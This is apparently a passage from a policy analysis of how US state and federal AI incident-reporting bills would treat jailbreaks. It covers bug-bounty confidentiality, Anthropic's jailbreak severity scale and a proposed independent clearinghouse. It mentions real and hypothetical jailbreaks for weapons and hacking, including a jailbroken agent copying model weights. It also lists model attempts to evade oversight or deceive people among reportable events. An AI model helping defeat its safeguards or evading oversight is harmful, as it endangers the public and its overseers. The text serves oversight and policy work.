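The public already learns more about safeguards from developers' own threat reports and from outside tests than it is likely to learn from the state laws.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| State incident reports | That a model was involved in very serious harm | Most misuse, and usually the safeguard that failed |
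| Developers' threat reports | How real criminals and spies got past safeguards | Cases the developer missed or chose not to publish, and usually the number of attempts |
| Outside tests | How often an attack works under known conditions | How often real misusers try it, and what harm follows |

Anthropic's account of the spying campaign that used Claude Code, a good example of a threat report, described how the attackers got round Claude's refusal training and how much of the work Claude did. Neither state would require a developer to include any of this in an incident report. Guru told the August hearing that when somebody gets round one of Anthropic's safeguards, the company fixes the problem and publishes it. But Anthropic decides what to publish, and it can describe only the misuse it catches, so readers cannot tell from the number of cases in a threat report how many there were in total.

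Outside testers know how many times they tried, so they can calculate a failure rate and compare one developer's safeguards with another's. But this rate doesn't measure how often safeguards fail in use. A specialist who spends a month attacking a model will get much further than most scammers, while a large criminal group might have more patience than any tester. A jailbreak that works nearly every time in testing is strong evidence of a weakness, but doesn't show how many criminals have found it.

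The testers also can't always disclose what they found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks that the company has fixed, unless it expressly consents. Both companies grade the findings themselves, using criteria that the researchers cannot see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they have such programmes.

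Researchers who test without permission face other risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit this kind of research, so researchers may lose their accounts or face legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection.

After the US government shut off access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks that help with hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once the timing is agreed with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how severe such jailbreaks are. The scale would make findings from different companies easier to compare, but so far it covers only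 hacking.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to collect jailbreaks and publish how often they occur, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. The time to a fix may be the most useful measure, because it can be recorded without counting attempts and even if no one was harmed. OpenAI's John Lindsay proposed a similar standard at the August hearing, where, according to CalMatters, he said companies should be judged on how quickly they detect and fix the flaws that emerge after release. Neither state law requires a developer to report when it learned of a jailbreak or when it fixed it.

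## What would a reporting rule for safeguard failures look like?

A reporting rule for safeguard failures would apply when a developer learns that somebody has bypassed its safeguards and obtained seriously dangerous help, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Two bills in Congress would widen incident reporting, but only the AI Incident Reporting Act comes close to such a rule. If nobody is harmed, the other bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover a theft of model weights but not a jailbreak. New York's DFS office might be able to introduce such a rule by regulation, while California would need a new statute.

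### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill has the same four categories of critical safety incident as SB 53, but developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model, even if no one is killed or injured. The deception category is unchanged, and the catastrophic-risk category still requires harm and has the same thresholds.

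A jailbreak alone would therefore not count, for much the same reasons as under SB 53. The bill does not define "loss of control" either, and it does not require the loss of control to cause harm. If every jailbreak counted, developers would have to report even harmless ones, such as a user getting a model to tell a rude joke, to the federal government within 72 hours, which Congress is unlikely to want.

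The bill would still change the result in some cases of misuse. If somebody used stolen credentials to fine-tune away a model's refusal training, the developer would have to report it without waiting for an injury. The same is true if somebody jailbroke an AI agent and got it to copy the weights out of the developer's network.

The FRONTIER Act also adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. If a hacker gets a jailbroken model to write malware and uses it himself, the attack falls outside the state laws' definition, however much damage it does. It would probably qualify under the FRONTIER Act if it did more than $1 billion of damage and the model's help was "not publicly available". The bill does not define a cyber weapon, so a developer could dispute whether a particular program was one.

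A report would have to include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could require more by regulation, including which safeguard had failed. But the Under Secretary could raise, not lower, the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations, even though some very capable models may already be below it.

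The bill's audits might reveal more about jailbreaks than its incident reports would. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verifier. The verifier would report to the government at least every six months and include any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" it had found in the developer's control of catastrophic risk. An honest verifier would find it hard to leave out a universal jailbreak that defeated the developer's weapons filters.

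### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Moran, a Republican, introduced his bill on 25 June 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), developers would have seven days to report any of the following:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade human oversight, deceive people or get round safeguards;
- theft of model weights, or an attempted theft with a credible chance of success;
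- capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks;
- evidence that a model can, without prompting, greatly speed up AI research, where this could have serious implications for security or safety;
- capabilities that could materially help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- near misses, in which a serious incident or harm of one of these types was "reasonably likely to occur" but something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it.

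The Secretary of Commerce could add to this list by regulation. The Secretary would also decide which models the law covers, based on "capability or other thresholds", so a dangerous model would not be exempt just because its training used relatively little computing power.

The item about bypassing safeguards concerns attempts by the model, so it does not cover an ordinary jailbreak. The items about capabilities fit better, because a jailbreak that produces expert advice on nerve agents is good evidence that the model can give such advice. But the developer may have found and reported that ability before release. It could then argue that the jailbreak revealed a weakness in its filters, not a new capability.

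The near-miss provision is the best fit. Its examples of luck preventing harm include "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user", which describes a researcher who obtains instructions for a weapon but doesn't want to build it. A developer could object that harm was never reasonably likely while only the researcher knew about the jailbreak. But under that reading the example about intent would cover very little, so the test is probably meant to be what would have happened if a more dangerous person had found the same jailbreak.

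The provision does not apply when the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm. If a user got past every filter but the developer noticed his plans through account monitoring and banned him, the developer would not have to report a near miss. This exclusion is defensible because the safeguards worked as a whole, but officials would not learn that only the last one had stopped him.

Oddly, the bill has no provision specifically for harm that does happen. A successful attack is not a near miss, so the developer would have to report it as evidence of a dangerous capability or in the supplemental reports the bill requires when new information emerges. The Secretary could, and probably should, fill the gap by regulation.

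The reports would be far more useful for judging safeguards than those the states require. Each would have to give the date of discovery and any known "safeguard failure", attack method or suspected attacker. The bill also covers help with explosives, so a developer might have to report the kind of bomb-making advice that Boko Haram obtained, if it posed a serious enough risk to public safety.

### Where the bills stand

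LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and records that Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) went to the same committee. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that no AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first, although their sponsors could reintroduce them.

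Two other House bills are less relevant to jailbreaks. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would create a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws. The database could be useful to researchers, but a developer that wanted to conceal a jailbreak could decline to take part. A "kill switch" bill, described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would apply to events such as ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage or a model's attempt to evade shutdown. Those thresholds are much lower than the states' thresholds for catastrophic risk, but most of the listed events still depend on harm or on the model's behaviour.

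### Reporting whatever is most informative

Arnold and Llerena instead propose that developers report the information most likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They suggest including unexpected events, signs of advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security.

Their main criticism of the current laws is that a developer must often reach a conclusion about an incident before reporting it. For example, it may take an investigation to determine whether an incident demonstrates a greater catastrophic risk, and the report should prompt that investigation. They would therefore define reportable incidents broadly where a report takes little effort, and narrowly where the disclosure is more demanding.

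This is a good principle for choosing what to report, but it would make a poor legal test by itself. A developer doesn't know everything the government knows, so it cannot easily predict which facts would be new to officials. It could also argue that the tenth jailbreak of its weapons filters was no longer informative, even if criminals were using that one. Arnold and Llerena partly address these problems by asking legislatures to let regulators refine the list of incidents over time. A regulator could then add the safeguard failures it wanted to hear about and remove those it already understood.

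### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI's August 2026 request to extend SB 53 to models in training would not cover jailbreaks by customers. The request, as quoted by The Next Web, concerned "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That describes the attack on Hugging Face, but not a customer jailbreaking a released model, even if the customer then uses it to attack Hugging Face.

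Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposed a related disclosure rule on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. A developer would have to notify an organisation promptly if a model under development got round that organisation's security and accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or data. The rule would apply even if nobody was injured, which is a large change from SB 53. Lehane wrote that OpenAI also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents and was still working out which ones, so it could later add jailbreaks by customers to its proposals.

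In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs of what OpenAI requested could form a "moat" protecting it from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. His objection would apply to any new duty, but it is stronger against compulsory monitoring of training, which OpenAI said had required substantial engineering and computing power, than against a short report about a jailbreak the developer already knows about.

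OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and the definition of a critical safety incident has not changed since.

### Anthropic's severity scale

A rule that covered jailbreaks would need to separate serious ones from trivial ones. Anthropic has published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

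An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the scores to find its level:

| Axis | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has | Help that would speed up even an expert |
| Breadth | How many hacking tasks the same technique works on | A technique that works on many targets or kinds of attack |
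| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill at using AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack | A model that does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. The assessor can raise that level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but cannot lower it.

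Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been substantial. If somebody used a jailbreak to find the same flaw today, there would be no capability gain, because every security scanner already detects it. The jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 even though the model had done the same thing.

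This makes sense for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because someone who uses a jailbreak to find a flaw that every scanner already detects has gained nothing from it.

### Could the scale set a legal threshold?

A law could require developers to report any jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above. Anthropic proposed the CJS scale to help developers and governments discuss jailbreaks consistently, not as a legal test, and it would need several changes to serve as one.

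The law would have to fix the date of the assessment. Otherwise, a developer could wait a few months until other tools had caught up and then score the jailbreak lower. Using the date the developer learned of the jailbreak would prevent this.

Legislators would also have to decide which tools a jailbroken model should be compared with. Anthropic's draft uses scanners, public hacking tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could include other companies' models. If five equally capable models all had the same weakness, each developer could point to the other four and give its own jailbreak a low score, so the most widespread failures could go unreported. The public-information exclusions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid a similar problem by not counting another foundation model as a public source, and a severity rule could do the same.

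A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. A developer could therefore lower the total score by getting the researcher to sign a confidentiality agreement, and perhaps avoid having to tell the government. A legal rule should probably ignore discoverability or assume that somebody else will find the technique.

A developer could also keep the score for breadth low by testing the jailbreak on only one or two tasks, so the law would need to require a minimum set of tests. Even with these changes, two honest assessors could disagree about how much a jailbreak would help an expert, and the scale would need counterparts for chemical, biological and other dangers.

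Somebody would have to do the scoring. The developer can do it fastest because it has the conversations and knows the model, but it has an obvious reason to choose a low score. Officials have less reason to do so, though they may lack the expertise. In a sensible compromise, the developer would send a brief notice of any jailbreak that might reach the threshold, and an independent assessor would decide whether the developer must file a full report.

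Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest something similar for developers' own programmes. A researcher who disagreed with a developer's grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include these cases in its published statistics. A developer that regularly graded serious jailbreaks too low would then damage its reputation.

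### Where can a researcher report a jailbreak?

Reports from outside researchers would be important to any such rule, but researchers often have no good place to send them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks are open only to researchers the companies have accepted. Researchers who are turned away or refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement have no dependable way to reach the right team privately. Publishing the jailbreak would alert the developer, but it would also give criminals a chance to use it before the developer could respond.

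Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but they could not describe the jailbreak technique, and neither option guaranteed a response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixes must take so long, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

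Good connections with developers help researchers only a little. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. The confidentiality agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn all of them.

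As a first step, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to accept reports year-round, publish how they grade them, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed. Confidentiality agreements should also allow researchers to tell governments and other affected companies what they found.

Their longer-term proposal, the independent clearinghouse, would publish statistics and also check who was submitting a jailbreak, grade its severity, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would then have a limited period to repair their models before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would pay researchers from a fund provided by the developers.

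Cybersecurity has had a similar system since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began accepting reports of software flaws and coordinating fixes with the affected companies. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can choose not to engage with it.

A clearinghouse could do the independent scoring that a severity rule needs, but it would not replace a legal duty on developers, because it would learn mostly about jailbreaks that researchers chose to submit. Criminals won't submit theirs, and the developer may be the only one who can see what they did. The clearinghouse would also have to stay independent of the developers paying for the rewards, and protect its files, which would be very attractive to thieves.

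### Four events under three rules

A series of hypothetical events shows how the proposals differ. In the first, a user gets a model to tell a rude joke. In the second, a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that unlocks expert help with many kinds of hacking, and tells only the developer. In the third, a criminal discovers the same jailbreak and uses it to attack a hospital, approving each step himself. In one version the attack fails because the hospital has disconnected its most important machines from the internet, and in the other it succeeds and three patients die.

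The table assumes that each rule covers the model and that the developer knows what happened. The severity rule is hypothetical and uses Anthropic's scale without the changes suggested above.

| Event | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | Report any jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude joke | No | No | No |
| Universal jailbreak found by a researcher | No | Probably, as a near miss | Probably, though the researcher's silence lowers the score |
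| Failed attack on a hospital | No | Yes, as a near miss | Very likely |
| Attack that kills three patients | No | Probably, as a dangerous capability or in a supplemental report | Very likely |

The answers would be the same under SB 53 and the RAISE Act as under the FRONTIER Act, because three deaths are far below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

The severity rule rates the jailbreak rather than the attack, so the three deaths would not by themselves change the score. Officials would want to know about the deaths, so a good rule would combine a test for dangerous jailbreaks with a separate test for actual harm, with a threshold much lower than 50 casualties.

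### Too many reports

Researchers can produce many jailbreaks by combining known tricks. With 20 tricks, there are 190 possible pairs. If half the pairs worked, a developer that had to report each one separately would file 95 reports, even though fixing a few weaknesses might stop most of the jailbreaks.

A rule could avoid this by letting developers group jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness, as long as they state how many they found. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports for less urgent matters. Developers could list researchers' jailbreaks in a quarterly summary, like the ones on internal risk, and send urgent reports only when someone had used one in an attack or was likely to do so soon.

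The rule would also need to exclude jailbreaks that unlock only mild or widely available material. A developer unsure about a borderline case could include it in the next summary with little extra work.

### Leaks of dangerous details

Moran's bill would exempt reports from federal, state and local disclosure laws, which would help keep working jailbreaks out of public files. But it would also require the Secretary to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about certain reports, within 48 hours if the risk was imminent or ongoing. Sharing technical details with more people increases the chance of a leak.

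Most readers of a report don't need the prompts, so a developer could leave them out and state only which kind of safeguard failed, what help the user obtained, and when the developer discovered and fixed the problem. It could send the jailbreak technique separately to a small technical body, such as a clearinghouse, because specialists would need it to judge whether other models had the same weakness.

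### The incentive not to look

If developers must report the jailbreaks they find, they have a reason to search less, especially if the reports could later help people sue them. This is probably the strongest argument against a broader rule. Moran's bill would apply when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened, so a company that never looked would often have nothing to report.

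The bill reduces the fear of lawsuits by barring the use of a report as evidence in a case against the developer that filed it. A victim could still sue by proving the same facts from other sources. The bill also bars governments from using the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Officials could still use the information to respond to a threat to public safety, but the restriction might make it harder to write better rules for that company based on what they learned.

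Protection from lawsuits does not give a developer a reason to look for safeguard failures. The minimum standards that Arnold and Llerena want for risk assessments would also help. A law could require developers to test their safeguards regularly, search for misuse and accept outside reports, and auditors could check that they did.

A duty to report could also make it harder for companies to ignore researchers. If Moran's bill had been in force and had covered the model, Barton-Cooper's message to SpaceXAI about a chemical weapons jailbreak would have given the company good reason to believe that something reportable had happened. Ignoring the message could then have led to a penalty of up to $2 million, and each further day of delay would have counted as a separate offence.

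### Who could change the state rules?

New York could adopt a reporting rule without a new statute, though the extent of its power is uncertain. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act gives the DFS office rulemaking power and lists examples of what its rules may cover. One example is information provided after a critical safety incident, which would cover only events that already qualify as incidents. But the list is not exhaustive, so the office could argue that it may also require separate reports about failed safeguards if those reports would help safety and transparency.

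A developer could challenge such a rule by arguing that the section lets the office "consider" new requirements but does not expressly let it impose them. This argument is weak because an agency hardly needs permission to consider requirements, so the provision would do little if it allowed only that. A better argument is that New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that covered failed safeguards and then replaced it with one that did not. A court might decide that the office cannot restore that coverage by regulation.

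The office cannot change the definition of a critical safety incident, because the statute sets it. It would have to create a different kind of report, which might be harder to keep confidential. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risk from public records requests, but does not mention other reports the office might require. Developers would have to rely on more general exemptions to keep the details of a jailbreak secret. The office could reduce the risk of disclosure by asking only for non-technical information.

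It is also uncertain whether the penalties would apply. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to transmit a document "required to be published or transmitted under this article". That probably includes a document required by a regulation made under the article, but a developer could dispute it.

A reporting rule could also come from a bill introduced in May 2026 by Senator Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act's replacement text. The bill, which has not become law, would require the DFS office to set minimum standards for large developers' safety frameworks by July 2028. The office could use those standards to require each framework to include a procedure for reporting serious jailbreaks, although the bill does not mention jailbreaks. Developers must follow their own frameworks, so the procedure would be binding.

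California's agencies have less discretion. Cal OES cannot add a category of incident, and the annual review of SB 53's definitions does not cover "critical safety incident," so the legislature would have to amend the law. It could add a fifth category for cases in which someone bypasses a safeguard and gets expert help with a listed weapon or a serious cyberattack. Removing the injury requirement from the existing categories, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, would still leave out most jailbreaks.

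Congress could prevent both states from making these changes. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations for catastrophic risks on AI developers, and names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the bill targets. If Congress passed the bill as drafted, a state rule requiring developers to report dangerous jailbreaks would probably be invalid, and the federal law would not require those reports either.
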